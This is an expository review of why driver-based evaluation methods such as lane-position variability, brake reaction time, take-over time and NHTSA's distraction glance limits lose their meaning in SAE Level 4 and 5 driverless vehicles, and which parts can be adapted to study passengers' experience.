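# Evaluating user experience when the driver becomes a passenger: why driver-based methods fail at SAE Levels 4 and 5, and what replaces them

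## What changes when nobody on board is driving

In the car industry, user experience evaluation is the study of how people perceive and respond to a vehicle and its displays and controls. It developed around the driver, so a navigation screen or voice assistant did well if a person could use it and still hold the lane, brake in time and keep their eyes mostly on the road. Some vehicles now do all of the driving themselves, and in California alone the public takes more than a million rides a month in them. Evaluators can still run many of the old tests in these vehicles and get numbers, but it is no longer obvious what those tests measure when nobody inside is driving.

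### Who has to act when something goes wrong

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering society. Its recommended practice J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, last revised in April 2021, sorts driving automation into six levels. A reader can understand most of it by asking who has to act when something goes wrong.

| Level | Who drives | Who must act when something goes wrong | Role of the person on board |
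|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | The human, with more or less assistance | The human, at any moment and without a prompt | Driver |
| 3 | The automation, within stated limits | The human, on request | Take-over-ready user |
| 4 | The automation, within stated limits | The automation, by coming to a safe stop | Passenger |
| 5 | The automation, wherever and whenever a competent human could | The automation | Passenger |

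A person using a Level 2 feature is still the driver, even though the feature can steer and control speed at the same time, which may feel much like riding. According to the consumer version of SAE's chart, which the education campaign PAVE (2026) hands out, you are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals".

At Level 3 the person may look away from the road but has to drive when the automation issues a request. J3016 calls this person the "DDT fallback-ready user". DDT is the dynamic driving task, the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed and watching the road. Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* reproduces the sequence from J3016. The automation detects that it has a relevant fault or is about to leave its operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for). It then requests that the person take over driving,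 and disengages after an appropriate time.

The border between Levels 3 and 4 determines whether there is a driver to evaluate. According to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, the 2021 revision of the SAE levels allowed for some automated fallback at Level 3 and some alerts to the people on board at Level 4, so neither feature is enough to identify a car's level. The web page *Driving Automation Definitions* gives a more useful test: at Level 3 a person will have to drive, if prompted, to keep the trip safe, while at Level 4 they may have to drive to reach the destination. If a Level 4 car nears the end of the freeway it can handle while its owner is asleep, it stops somewhere safe and the owner arrives late. Rules from the Iowa Legislature (2025) likewise require somebody to answer a request to intervene at Level 3 but not at Level 4.

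FAME's *Passenger* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary of automated driving, defines a passenger as a user in the vehicle "who has no role in the operation of that vehicle". A safety operator, a trained employee who rides in a test vehicle and can intervene, is therefore not a passenger, even on a trip where they don't intervene.

J3016 assigns the roles of driver and passenger according to how the driving system is designed, not how the person behaves. In SAE's example, a driver who neglects the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. Someone who spends a robotaxi ride staring at the traffic and pressing an imaginary brake is still a passenger, with no duty to do either. An evaluator can identify the role from the specification, but has to find out from the person whether they feel like a passenger.

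The levels also describe the feature engaged at the moment, not the whole vehicle, so a person's role can change during a trip. At Level 4, pedals and a steering wheel "may or may not be installed", according to the SAE (2022) chart. A private car might have them, along with a Level 4 feature for freeways and nothing comparable for town. The owner drives to the on-ramp, engages the feature, reads for forty minutes, and drives again from the exit. FAME uses nearly this example, in which the owner is a driver, then a passenger, then a driver again. FAME's *User* (2025) adds that these roles can occur in varying order within a trip but never overlap. A single score for the whole journey would blend two different situations. On the last stretch, lane-keeping is again a fair measure of a human, and it may be more interesting than usual because that person has just spent forty minutes reading.

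### Driverless services in late 2026

Level 4 is an ordinary commercial service in a growing number of places. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, began opening rides to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, which brought it to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By December, a fully driverless service had opened on the Las Vegas Strip, and fleets were growing on three continents (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*).

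California has the most detailed public ride counts because its Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) requires companies to file them. CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* sets out the filing requirements and shows Waymo as the only company filing under the commission's deployment programme through June 2026. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses a compilation of the third-quarter filings to put Waymo's driverless rides in the state at 1,528,823 for September, or about 51,000 a day, and at 4.08 million for the quarter. The count excludes Zoox and Tesla rides. According to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*, Zoox reports under a separate pilot programme and was still giving free rides in San Francisco in August. Tesla's California rides run on the kind of permit a limousine firm holds, and a commission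 official said in March that Tesla was not operating an autonomous vehicle service there.

The filings also show that Waymo's remote staff help when a car gets stuck. They did so 161,824 times in the third quarter, by Hubbard's figures, or about 4 times for every 100 rides. The cars drove nearly half of their miles without a rider, so passengers sat through only some of those stops. J3016 calls the helper a remote assistant, and the rider remains a passenger throughout, waiting while the assistant helps.

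All of this is Level 4. Waymo's cars work within set territories, and the limits can change. The company halted freeway driving for more than two months in 2026 and resumed at the end of July. On SAE's chart, a Level 5 feature can drive everywhere in all conditions. No Level 5 vehicle is in service, so research on passengers at that level has to rely on simulation, staging or imagination.

### Experience, usability and acceptance

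*Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), the ISO standard better known as ISO 9241-210, defines user experience (UX) as what a person perceives, and how they respond, when they use a product or service or expect to use it (the standard's term is "anticipated use"). According to a note to the definition, these occur before, during and after use, and include emotions, beliefs, preferences, comfort and behaviour. ISO reviewed and confirmed the standard in 2025.

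The condensed form loses two details. The first is "anticipated use", which means that somebody who has only watched a video of a robotaxi already has a user experience in the standard's sense. A survey of such people is legitimate UX research, but it provides evidence about expectations, not rides. The second is that ISO counts people who use a system's output as users. The output of a driverless car is a journey, so a passenger who touches no controls is still a user.

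Usability is narrower than user experience. It is the extent to which particular people can use a product to reach particular goals effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction in a particular setting. The same definition applies to passengers, but their goals are different, such as getting the car to stop at the right kerb or changing the destination halfway.

Acceptance is harder to define, and ISO 9241-210 gives no definition. Researchers usually use it to mean willingness to use a system and, once the system is on the market, actual use. In practice, the meaning tends to depend on the questionnaire, so two studies can both report "acceptance" after asking rather different things. *Where We Come from and Where We Are Going* (Frison, Forster and colleagues, 2020), a review of human factors research on driving automation, found that the Van der Laan acceptance scale was the most frequent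 choice and that several versions of the technology acceptance model were also common. The review also pointed out that survey answers at the time could not be checked against behaviour, such as purchases or use. That check is now possible wherever a robotaxi service takes bookings.

Usability, user experience and acceptance can differ within a single ride. A passenger changes the destination in two taps at the first attempt, grips the seat all the way across town, and books again the next morning because the fare is low. Usability was good and the experience was poor, but the passenger has accepted the service. Trust and comfort are also separate qualities, and a good result on one of these is weak evidence of a good result on the others.

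### Three inherited methods and one assumption

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure reflects the quality it is supposed to measure. A host might judge the cooking by weighing what guests leave on their plates, which works tolerably well when the guests are hungry. If they have all eaten before they arrive, the host can still weigh the leftovers to the gram, but the weight is no longer evidence about the cooking. The link between the two depended on the guests being hungry, a condition the host never thought to write down.

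Established methods for evaluating cars rest on the unstated assumption that someone on board is driving. They fall into three families. Driver-performance measures quantify how well a person controls the vehicle or attends to the road, for example by how far the car drifts within its lane or how long the driver takes to brake. In task-based tests, a person does something with the interface, such as entering an address. In the dual-task version, the person also drives, and the decline in their driving shows how demanding the task was. Driving simulators put a person at the controls of a simulated car, and researchers trust the results to the extent that people drive in the simulator much as they would on a road.

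Each family of methods assumes that a human controls the vehicle. When nobody on board is driving, lane position can still be measured to the centimetre, but it describes the software's performance. The dual-task test loses its driving task, leaving only the secondary task. The simulator may still be a good place to study passengers, but it has traditionally been trusted because people steer and brake realistically in it, and passengers do neither.

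### What the field had been measuring

The review by Frison and colleagues shows how ingrained the assumption was. They asked 21 people, nearly all published researchers in the field, where such work appears. From the answers they chose three journals and three conferences, then collected every full empirical paper on Level 2 automation or higher published there from 2010 to 2018. Five reviewers sorted the resulting 161 papers by method, type of person studied, and the quality the researchers said they were measuring.

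Drivers were the subject in 126 of the papers (78%) and passengers in 15 (9%). The choice of automation levels does not fully explain this imbalance. Level 3 was the most common, with 94 papers, but 36 dealt with Level 4 and 32 with Level 5, and a paper could cover several levels. Since only 15 papers studied passengers, at least 21 of the 36 on Level 4 did not. Some of those will have been about pedestrians. Others presumably put someone in the driver's seat and studied them as a driver, although the vehicle did not need one.

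Of the papers in the review, 115 (71%) used a driving simulator in place of an automated vehicle, 20 used a real vehicle, and 12 used a Wizard of Oz set-up, where a hidden person does what participants believe the automation is doing. Nearly half the papers studied highways and only a fifth studied city streets, where most of today's robotaxi passengers ride. In 152 papers (94%), each participant took part in only one session. This is a serious gap in research on user experience because, according to the review, trust, acceptance and UX may take a long time to settle. A single session can't show, for example, whether a passenger who is nervous on the first ride is bored by the tenth.

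Safety was the quality researchers studied most, followed by trust, acceptance and workload. They usually studied safety by timing and grading the take-over, as 58 papers did, most often by recording how quickly the person braked, steered or put their hands back on the wheel. UX ranked far lower. Four papers measured it with a standardized questionnaire and four with interviews, and one of the UX papers recorded driving performance, including braking and lane changes. Across the whole collection, 84 papers used questionnaires that the researchers had written themselves, more than used any other method. This makes results hard to compare between laboratories.

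Researchers had decent reasons for all this. Frison and colleagues point out that the technology was not mature enough to put most participants in a real automated car, and that whether a human could step in when automation failed was the natural first question. Their sample covers only six venues, some experiments probably appear in it twice, and the reviewers recorded a quality only where a paper named it. It also stops in 2018, so it cannot show what researchers have done since robotaxis became common. But many of the methods a planner will find in the literature date from those years, and researchers designed a large share of them to find out how well a person takes the wheel back, which a passenger never has to do.

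## Sorting the driver-performance measures: which still mean something

Researchers can choose from many driver-performance measures. Frison and colleagues counted 89 parameters in the papers on safety alone. The seven kinds below recur throughout the literature, and their meaning depends on whether the human or the car is driving.

| Measure | With a human driving | With software driving |
|---|---|---|
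| Standard deviation of lateral position | How steadily the person steers | How steadily the controller steers |
| Headway and time to collision | How much margin the person leaves | How much margin the software leaves |
| Brake reaction time | How fast the person responds to a hazard | Nothing about the passenger |
| Detection response task | Attention left over from driving and any other task | Attention left over from the passenger's own activity, or sleepiness |
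| Glances off the road | Inattention to driving | Where the passenger likes to look |
| Mental workload | Demand of driving plus any other task | Demand of the passenger's own activity |
| Take-over time and quality | How fast and how well the person resumes driving | Nothing, unless the car can hand driving back |

### Lane position

The standard deviation of lateral position, or SDLP, measures weaving. The best-known way of recording it is a highway test from the 1980s. A person drives 100 km in the slower lane at a steady 95 km/h, beside an instructor with dual controls, while a camera on the roof tracks the distance to the lane marking. In *On-the-road driving performance after use of the antihistamines mequitazine and l-mequitazine*, the researchers sample the position four times a second, remove the data from overtaking and traffic disturbances, calculate the variance for each 5-km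 segment, pool the variances and take the square root.

Within a segment, the formula is the ordinary standard deviation, where each x is one lateral position, x̄ is their mean and N is the number of samples:

SDLP = √[ Σ(x − x̄)² ÷ (N − 1) ]

Five offsets from the lane centre of −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, −0.1 and −0.1 m have a mean of zero. Their squares are 0.04, 0.01, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0.16. Dividing by 4 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.20 m. Dividing by 5 would give 0.18 m, so the denominator is worth stating, although the choice makes no practical difference over a real 5-km segment with about 760 samples. A value of 0.20 m is realistic. Green, Wada and colleagues (2008) note in *Driving Performance* that eight of nine well-known earlier studies reported this statistic, typically at around 0.25 m.

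*Psychoactive Medication and Traffic Safety* treats SDLP as "the amount of vehicle control". According to *On-the-road driving performance and driving-related skills in older untreated insomnia patients*, SDLP depends mainly on the delay between what the driver senses, the driver's movement and the vehicle's response. The first two depend on the driver, so anything that slows the driver down, such as a sedative, makes the car wander further before a correction arrives. Researchers have calibrated SDLP against alcohol, and an average rise of 2.4 cm over placebo matches a blood alcohol concentration of 0.5 mg/ml.

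If the standard deviation of lateral position (SDLP) rises from 0.20 m to 0.23 m when a human is driving and a new display is switched on, the evaluator has good reason to suspect distraction. At Level 4, the whole delay in correcting the vehicle's position lies in sensors, computers and actuators, so SDLP describes the controller and the display cannot affect it. If SDLP still rises to 0.23 m after the evaluator swaps displays, something else caused the change, perhaps a crosswind, worn lane markings or an overnight software update. With enough samples the difference may well be statistically significant, which would make the evaluator more likely to blame the display wrongly.

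### Headway, time to collision and braking

Headway and time to collision describe the space in front of the car. Researchers get the distance from a range sensor or straight from the simulator. Time headway uses the distance between the same point on both vehicles, while time to collision uses the clear gap between them:

time headway = distance ÷ own speed

time to collision = gap ÷ (own speed − speed of the vehicle ahead)

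Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s, 30 m behind the rear bumper of a 5-metre car doing 15 m/s. The distance between their front bumpers is 35 m, so the headway is 1.75 seconds. The gap closes at 5 m/s, so the time to collision is 6 seconds. If the car ahead speeds up to 20 m/s, the headway at that moment is still 1.75 seconds, but the time to collision no longer has a finite value because the gap has stopped closing.

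Low values on measures such as time to collision suggest that a human driver is following too closely or responding late. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2020), a technical report on human performance in automated driving, gives a minimum time to collision below 1 or 1.5 seconds as an example of a near miss. When software drives, it chooses the gap, so the values describe its settings and the surrounding traffic.

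The calculations behind driver-performance measures remain valid. SAE's *Operational Definitions of Driving Performance Measures and Statistics* (2023), known as J2944, defines these measures so that readers can compare studies. Paul Green notes on CPS-VO, a website for researchers, that it covers both vehicles that people drive and vehicles that drive themselves. The contents list from SAE (2015) separates drivers' pedal and steering responses from measures of the vehicle's movement. This division is useful to a planner because only the movement measures still apply in a driverless car, where they describe how the software drives.

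Brake reaction time, a measure of the driver's responses, runs from the start of a hazard, such as a car ahead braking, to the first press on the brake pedal. Geitner (2018), in *New Knowledge and Methods for Mitigating Driver Distraction*, notes that drivers react more slowly to sudden changes when their attention is off the road. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2021), in *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention*, report that drivers responded slowly to a braking car when they had to rely on peripheral vision. At 95 km/h, a car travels about 13 metres further if the driver takes an extra half second to brake.

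Brake reaction time can't be measured for a passenger, who has no brake. Some passengers stamp on the floor, and an evaluator could film it, but the movement would be a sign of alarm, and a faster stamp would not mean better performance.

### The argument from loss of control

The case against these measures has three steps:

1. Lane position, headway and braking carry information about a person only if a change in that person can change how the car moves.
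2. At Levels 4 and 5, a passenger has no part in moving the car.
3. Variation in these measures therefore carries no information about the passenger, and a difference between two displays is not evidence about the displays.

Researchers already accept much of this at lower levels of automation. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2020), a companion report on designing take-over experiments, states that input on the main vehicle controls cannot measure the driver's state while the automation is driving. Most of the studies it covers on readiness to take over therefore used video of the face to measure gaze, blinks and pupil size.

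The second step needs a qualification, since a passenger may be able to press a stop button or choose a gentler driving style. If a confusing display leads people to stop the car by mistake, the display has changed how the car moves. It makes sense to count the mistaken presses directly, because they will have little or no effect on average headway.

Passing the first step is necessary but not sufficient, and these measures were far from perfect even for drivers. Green and colleagues took existing recordings of 96 people driving normally and coded 2,914 four-second clips of their faces. They counted a driver as distracted if the head pointed away from the road for at least four consecutive frames, at five frames a second. Distraction had almost no effect on most single statistics of steering, heading, throttle and speed, though distracted drivers went about 6% slower. The theory predicted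 that drivers would hold the throttle still more often when distracted, but they did so more often when they weren't. Differences were clearer only within particular combinations of road type and driver age. Four seconds is a short time in which to detect weaving, so these results don't discredit SDLP, but they weaken the case for keeping a measure because it worked for drivers.

### Measures taken from the person

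The detection response task, glance measures and workload measures don't depend on the car's movement, so the driver's loss of control doesn't invalidate them. They still measure something in passengers, but the standard for judging whether a result is good or bad no longer applies.

In the detection response task, or DRT, a light, sound or vibration occurs every 3 to 5 seconds and the participant presses a button attached to a finger. *Detection-Response Task* defines a hit as a press between 100 and 2,500 milliseconds after the stimulus. Researchers compare response times and hit rates with and without the task they are studying, and interpret slower responses and more misses as signs of greater cognitive load, the demand that a task places on higher-level thinking.

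*Road vehicles* (ISO 17488, 2016; confirmed 2025), the standard for the detection-response task (DRT), mainly concerns secondary tasks, such as talking to a voice assistant, and does not imply a direct relationship with crash risk. For example, watching a pedestrian for several seconds may take little thought, but it is still dangerous if it takes the driver's eyes off the road ahead. The standard also advises caution with tasks that need a button press every second or so, because busy hands alone may slow responses.

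The DRT doesn't require driving. The ISO standard includes a non-driving set-up, and two experiments suggest that it works. In *The Tactile Detection Response Task*, Young, Hsieh and Seaman gave people an easy and a harder version of a spoken memory task. The harder version slowed responses by 90 milliseconds in the laboratory (16 people) and by 135 milliseconds on the road (15 people). The US road safety agency NHTSA also compared driving with non-driving conditions. People responded faster without driving, but the differences between tasks were consistent, with radio tuning the most demanding. Hit rates without driving were too close to the maximum to separate the tasks, so response times are the better measure in a parked car.

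An evaluator could therefore use the DRT to compare two ways of changing a destination in a robotaxi. The result would be about usability, because a passenger, unlike a driver, does not need to keep attention free for the road.

Using the DRT to judge the ride itself is much harder, because people respond slowly both when they have too much to do and when they have too little (Biondi, 2024, *Adopting Stimulus Detection Tasks for Cognitive Workload Assessment*). Some researchers have attributed slower responses under automation to the extra workload of supervising the system, and others to boredom or drowsiness. Biondi's own group chose the second explanation, based on the literature they were working from. The on-road study in *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands Between Manual and Partially Automated* found no difference either way, with hit rates of about 95% and above. Vasta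 and Biondi (2025) call the findings mixed in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*.

Those studies concerned automation that still needed a human. DRT scores are more ambiguous for passengers, because passengers can fall asleep. A sleeping passenger would get the worst possible score, though the ride might be excellent. Biondi recommends adding self-reports or physiological measures, which would help distinguish sleep from overload. But the test would still interrupt the passenger every four seconds, or 300 times in a 20-minute ride, which few people would consider normal.

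Researchers record glances with an eye tracker or by having people code video of the face. TNO (2021), a Dutch research organisation, cites glances of more than 2 seconds away from the road ahead as a criterion for driver distraction, and pass-or-fail distraction tests use similar limits. Even for drivers, gaze is an imperfect guide to what they notice, because people can look straight at something and fail to notice it, or notice it without looking at it directly (Kotseruba and Tsotsos). The limit has no purpose for passengers, who can watch a film for 20 minutes without doing anything wrong.

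Researchers usually measure mental workload with a questionnaire. The most common one in the review by Frison and colleagues was the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which appeared in 17 papers. It asks about mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The simplest score is the mean of the six ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher numbers mean more load or worse performance. Suppose a passenger rates a change of destination at 30, 5, 20, 10, 25 and 60, in that order. The low mean of 25 hides the frustration rating of 60, which may be the most useful of the six for a passenger.

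The question also has to name a task, because "How demanding was the drive?" was a question for a driver. ISO's report on human performance notes that from Level 3 upwards, when driving is no longer the person's main task, the "secondary" task can itself be the primary one. Researchers can therefore reasonably ask how demanding it was to find the car, read the screen or work on a laptop. It is less clear what counts as a good score, since low workload could mean a relaxed passenger or a bored one. Roth (2023), in *Evaluation of the In-vehicle Experience*, notes that existing automotive guidelines give no thresholds for cognitive distraction, so there is no official limit to use either.

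### Take-over time and quality

Take-over time runs from the automation's request to the moment when the person intervenes or switches the automation off. ISO divides it into smaller steps, including stopping the other activity, looking up, finding the road, reaching for the wheel and starting to steer or brake. These help an evaluator to see where a slow person lost the time. Whether the take-over was fast enough depends on the time budget, the interval between the request and the point that the automation cannot handle:

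remaining time = time budget − (take-over time + time to complete the manoeuvre)

If a takeover request comes 10 seconds before the car reaches roadworks, and the person needs 4 seconds to take over and 3 to change lanes, 3 seconds remain.

Quality measures describe what happens next, including collisions, near misses, hard braking and SDLP, preferably compared with the same person's ordinary driving. Trained raters can also score video from 1 to 10, where 1 is perfect, 4 to 6 means driving errors, and 10 means a collision or loss of control. ISO warns that the situation matters, since the same swerve may avoid one accident and cause another.

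SDLP also depends on the manoeuvre. *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation on drivers' lane changing* used it to judge human steering while people overtook a slower vehicle. SDLP was 1.45 m in the partly automated drive and 1.39 m in manual driving, a small but statistically significant difference. Both values are about seven times the 0.20 m in the worked example because the drivers were changing lanes on purpose.

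A robotaxi never asks its passenger to take over, so there is no take-over time to measure. In a private car with a Level 4 freeway feature, the driver regains control at the take-over, and lane position, headway and braking then describe human driving again. ISO accordingly limits its concepts to Levels 1 to 3, plus any level at which a driver can resume control.

But a slow take-over is less serious in such a car. Geitner's concern that a distracted person could miss the handover message still applies, but at Level 4 the likely result is an unplanned stop. Poor steering after the take-over is still just as dangerous.

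The typical handover will also be different, because a Level 4 freeway feature can predict its exit miles ahead and give plenty of notice. ISO's report is mainly concerned with limits that arrive at shorter notice. An evaluator can borrow its definitions, but should be wary of comparing handover times with results from urgent take-overs, since a person with five minutes' notice may sensibly finish an email first.

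### Take-over time and experience in the San Francisco Bay Area

Even where take-over time is a valid measure of performance, it may be of little use for judging the experience. Johansson, Mullaart Söderholm and colleagues (2021), in *The Decline of User Experience in Transition from Automated Driving*, compared the two directly. They put 20 daily car commuters in a modified Volvo XC90 in rush-hour traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area. A professional driver in the back seat secretly simulated the automation using hidden controls. The automation was available only in congested traffic at up to 60 km/h, and participants could use their phones or eat while it was on.

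When traffic sped up, the car issued a take-over request with a visual prompt, a sound and a tug on the seat belt, and repeated it more forcefully after 10 seconds. To take over, participants had to hold down two buttons on the steering wheel for 0.6 seconds. Across the 58 analysed take-overs that followed a request, the mean time was 8.73 seconds and the median 7.69, with a range from 1.18 to 24.34.

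After the drive, the participants gave interviews, and each drew a curve of how good or bad each part had felt. Fourteen of the 20 curves fell at the change from automated to manual driving, nine of them steeply. Four stayed level and two rose. In the interviews, nine people described the take-over as stressful, seven felt relaxed and three were confused. One participant found it "really nice to feel like a passenger instead".

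The researchers then averaged each person's take-over times, sorted the averages into three or four groups, and checked whether people with similar experiences fell into the same groups. The interviews showed no clear link. The curves were inconclusive, although most people with level curves took over quickly, and so did most people with steeply falling ones. Johansson and colleagues suggest that the first group liked the procedure, while the second hurried because they felt stressed, or felt stressed because they thought they had to hurry, a difference that take-over times don't show.

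This result comes from 20 people, so it does not show that take-over time and experience are unrelated. Traffic differed between drives, participants had between two and five periods of automation, and averaging the times hides any learning. Johansson and colleagues point out that people's judgements drew on things outside the take-over, such as whether they liked the automation or enjoyed driving. Timing stopped only when the automation was fully off, and some people didn't hold the buttons long enough, so a few of the slow times may reflect trouble with the buttons more than a slow response.

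The result is still a useful warning for planners. A design team could shorten take-over time with a louder alarm and a harder tug on the belt, yet make the experience worse. And if take-over time was a doubtful guide to the experience of participants who had to drive when asked, it offers no basis for judging the experience of people who will never take over.

### Gaze and acceleration with a new meaning

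Some of the old recordings, such as gaze, are worth keeping for a different purpose. A passenger who keeps looking up at the road may be worried, and Frison and colleagues cite earlier research that used the number of gaze switches as an indicator of trust. The passenger could equally be curious or enjoying the view. In the Bay Area study, 65% of participants did something unrelated to driving at least once, but all of them still looked repeatedly at the road or the instruments. They had good reason to, since the car might ask them to drive at any moment. A robotaxi passenger has no such reason, which makes the same glances more interesting but not much easier to interpret. Bhide, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) review such driver-state measures with passengers in mind in *Defining, measuring, and modeling passenger's in-vehicle experience and acceptance of automated vehicles*. An evaluator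 who records gaze should also ask people why they looked.

After a take-over, acceleration helps measure the driver's performance, and ISO gives braking at 4 or 6 m/s² as an example of strong or emergency braking. In a driverless car, the same braking is a possible cause of the passenger's experience rather than an outcome, so the evaluator can compare it with what the passenger felt at that moment. Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2026), in *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction*, combine vehicle data with passengers' body signals in this way.

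Headway and lane position can serve the same purpose. Evaluators can't use them to infer the passenger's state, because the passenger doesn't control the car, but a car that follows a lorry closely or wanders in its lane may well make somebody uneasy. Evaluators still need to measure that unease separately, because the same hard stop for a cyclist may annoy a passenger who was reading and reassure one who had seen the cyclist.

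## Task-based tests: what to drop, keep and rewrite

Most of the tasks in task-based tests still apply in a driverless car, because passengers also enter addresses and look for radio stations. This makes the tests seem easier to carry over than brake reaction time, but their pass marks depend on somebody having to watch the road.

### Driving while doing something else

A dual-task test compares driving with and without a second task. It relies on people having limited attention, so any attention they give the screen is not available for the road.

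The lane change test, which ISO 26022 sets out, is a simple version. The participant drives along a straight, simulated three-lane road at a constant 60 km/h, and signs show which lane to move into. A run has 18 lane changes in 3 km and takes three minutes. The evaluator compares the participant's path with a model path that changes lanes promptly at every sign:

mean deviation = area between the two paths ÷ distance driven

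Suppose each change crosses one lane 3.5 m wide, and the participant matches the model path but starts every change a second late because of the screen. The car covers 16.7 m in that second, so each late start adds about 58.3 m² (16.7 × 3.5) to the area between the two paths. Eighteen late starts add 1,050 m², which is a mean deviation of 0.35 m over 3,000 m. Missing one sign and spending 150 m in the wrong lane would add 525 m², as much as nine late starts.

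In a fuller version of the test, NHTSA researchers had people follow a car and watch for targets on a simulated road while using a Toyota Prius V's built-in system. The researchers recorded eyes-off-road time, weaving, delay in following the car ahead, and the number of targets spotted.

It makes sense to drop the lane change test altogether for robotaxis, because the passenger has no driving path to compare with the model. An evaluator could supply a path by having the passenger play a driving game, but the result would show how well people change their destination while playing the game.

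### The two-second and twelve-second limits

NHTSA's voluntary *Guidelines for Reducing Visual-Manual Driver Distraction* (2013) give carmakers two ways to decide whether a function should be locked while someone is driving.

One way uses a driving simulator. Each of 24 participants follows a car at 50 mph, staying about 70 m behind it, and does the task once. The evaluator times every glance away from the road ahead. The task passes only if at least 21 of the 24 people meet each of these limits:

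- No more than 15% of their glances away from the road (rounded up) last longer than 2.0 seconds.
- Their glances away from the road last 2.0 seconds or less on average.
- Their glances away from the road add up to 12.0 seconds or less.

Suppose a participant sets a destination with eight glances of 1.1, 1.3, 1.2, 2.3, 1.4, 1.0, 1.6 and 1.5 seconds. One of the eight glances (12.5%) is too long, the mean is about 1.4 seconds and the total is 11.4 seconds, so the participant meets all three limits. Even a one-second ninth glance would bring the total to 12.4 seconds, and the participant would fail the third limit.

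The other way is the occlusion test, which involves no driving. The participant wears goggles that alternate between clear and opaque every 1.5 seconds until the task is finished, which imitates a driver looking back and forth between screen and road. Participants may keep working the controls while they can't see. Each of the 24 participants does the task five times, and the evaluator averages the total time that person's goggles were clear. The task passes if that average is 12.0 seconds or less for at least 21 participants. Twelve seconds is eight views, so a participant who needs all eight in full takes 22.5 seconds, including the time the goggles are opaque.

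Nobody drives during an occlusion test, so an evaluator could run it unchanged on a robotaxi's screen. If choosing a film took 31 seconds of clear viewing, the task would be a bad failure for a driver, but for a passenger the result would only show how long the choice took.

According to Radio World, NHTSA used tuning a radio as the reference task for its 12-second limit, and research suggested that this task corresponds to a total of 12 seconds looking away from the road. The limit is therefore a judgement about how much driver distraction to tolerate, based on a distraction that people already accepted, and no equivalent exists for passengers.

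NHTSA's guidelines already treat passengers differently from drivers. They exclude devices located solely behind the front seats, and they cover a front passenger's device only if a belted driver could reasonably reach and see it. A robotaxi has no driver, so every occupant is in effect a back-seat passenger.

A private car with a Level 4 freeway feature is harder to test, because the limits make sense only while the owner is driving. NHTSA's definition of driving covers any time the motor is on and the car is out of Park, with no exception for automation, so the planner has to write one into the test plan. The evaluator should also check that any film that is playing stops when the owner starts driving again.

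### Parts of the distraction tests worth keeping

NHTSA's way of defining a task works as well for passengers. A testable task has a goal, a start state, an end state and a specified method, all fixed before testing. For example, "starting from the home screen, set the destination to this address" is testable, but "use the navigation" is not. An error occurs when the participant has to backtrack or delete an entry. NHTSA also recommends that a device respond within 0.25 seconds, show clearly that it is working if the response takes more than 2 seconds, and let people resume an interrupted task where they left off. Being able to resume will help passengers who look up because the car brakes while they are entering an address.

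Other parts need rewriting, including the rules on participants. NHTSA asks for licensed drivers who drive at least 3,000 miles a year and have used a phone while driving, which would exclude many of the people who would benefit most from a self-driving car. Participants also practise each task until they feel comfortable with it. This makes sense when testing visual demand, but first-time robotaxi riders get no practice.

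A passenger test should treat errors as findings. In the simulator test, NHTSA sets aside the data of anyone who makes an error and adds another participant, until 24 people have done the task without errors or four have failed to meet the limits. If 30 people tried to change a destination and six moved the pick-up point by mistake, the evaluator would judge the task on the other 24, although those six errors would probably be the most useful result for a passenger test. NHTSA does keep a record of errors, but it calls a task unreasonably difficult only when more than half of the trials contain one, and in this example only 20% do.

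### From simultaneous to sequential tasks at Level 3

The dual-task model already fit Level 3 poorly before robotaxis became common. At that level, the person does something else first and drives afterwards, so researchers describe a shift from a dual-task to a sequential-task paradigm.

This changes when an evaluator has to measure the effect of a task. Typing an email at the wheel affects a driver's steering during the typing, but for a Level 3 user the effect appears after they stop, in how long they take to work out what is happening on the road and how well they then drive. Frank and Kusch (2024), in *Hochautomatisiertes Fahren* (highly automated driving), note that the effect depends on the kind of task and the mental resources it takes up. The earlier task can even help. Naujoks, Hergeth and colleagues (2020), in *Test and Evaluation Methods for Human-Machine Interfaces of Automated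 Vehicles*, suggest that what used to count as distraction might become "controlled engagement", with activities that keep people from getting tired. They also conclude that evaluators cannot easily transfer the established test methods to automated driving.

In a robotaxi, no driving follows the email, so evaluators can drop the sequential test as well.

Level 3 brought another problem, because people have to know whose turn it is to drive. US federal policy sets out five things that an automated vehicle should at least be able to tell its user: that the automation is working properly, is engaged, is unavailable, has a malfunction, or is requesting that the person take over. The policy gives no method for checking this. Schömig, Wiedemann and colleagues (2020), in *Checklist for Expert Evaluation of HMIs of Automated Vehicles*, a group that includes Naujoks and Forster, describe a procedure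 for doing so. (HMI stands for human-machine interface, meaning the displays, sounds and controls.)

Evaluators first list every state the system can be in and every switch between states, such as from Level 2 to Level 3. Two experts then inspect the interface for each state and switch. Finally, ordinary users try the interface in a study with standard tasks and measures.

For the inspection, one expert drives while the other sits alongside and gives instructions, and then they swap seats and repeat the drive. Both should know about interface design but have no experience of the vehicle. Each separately rates 20 items as a major concern, a minor concern, no concern, in need of measurement, or not applicable, and they then agree on a joint rating. For example, the display should show the system's mode continuously, the colour code for system states should use no more than five colours, and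 urgent messages should reach more than one sense.

Two experts can do this early, before a design becomes expensive to change. Much of the list also suits passengers, including the items on legible text, plain language and colour-blindness. Some items need new wording. For example, after a sensor failure, a Level 3 interface should show the consequences and the steps the operator must take, whereas a passenger needs to know what the car is about to do and that they can stay where they are.

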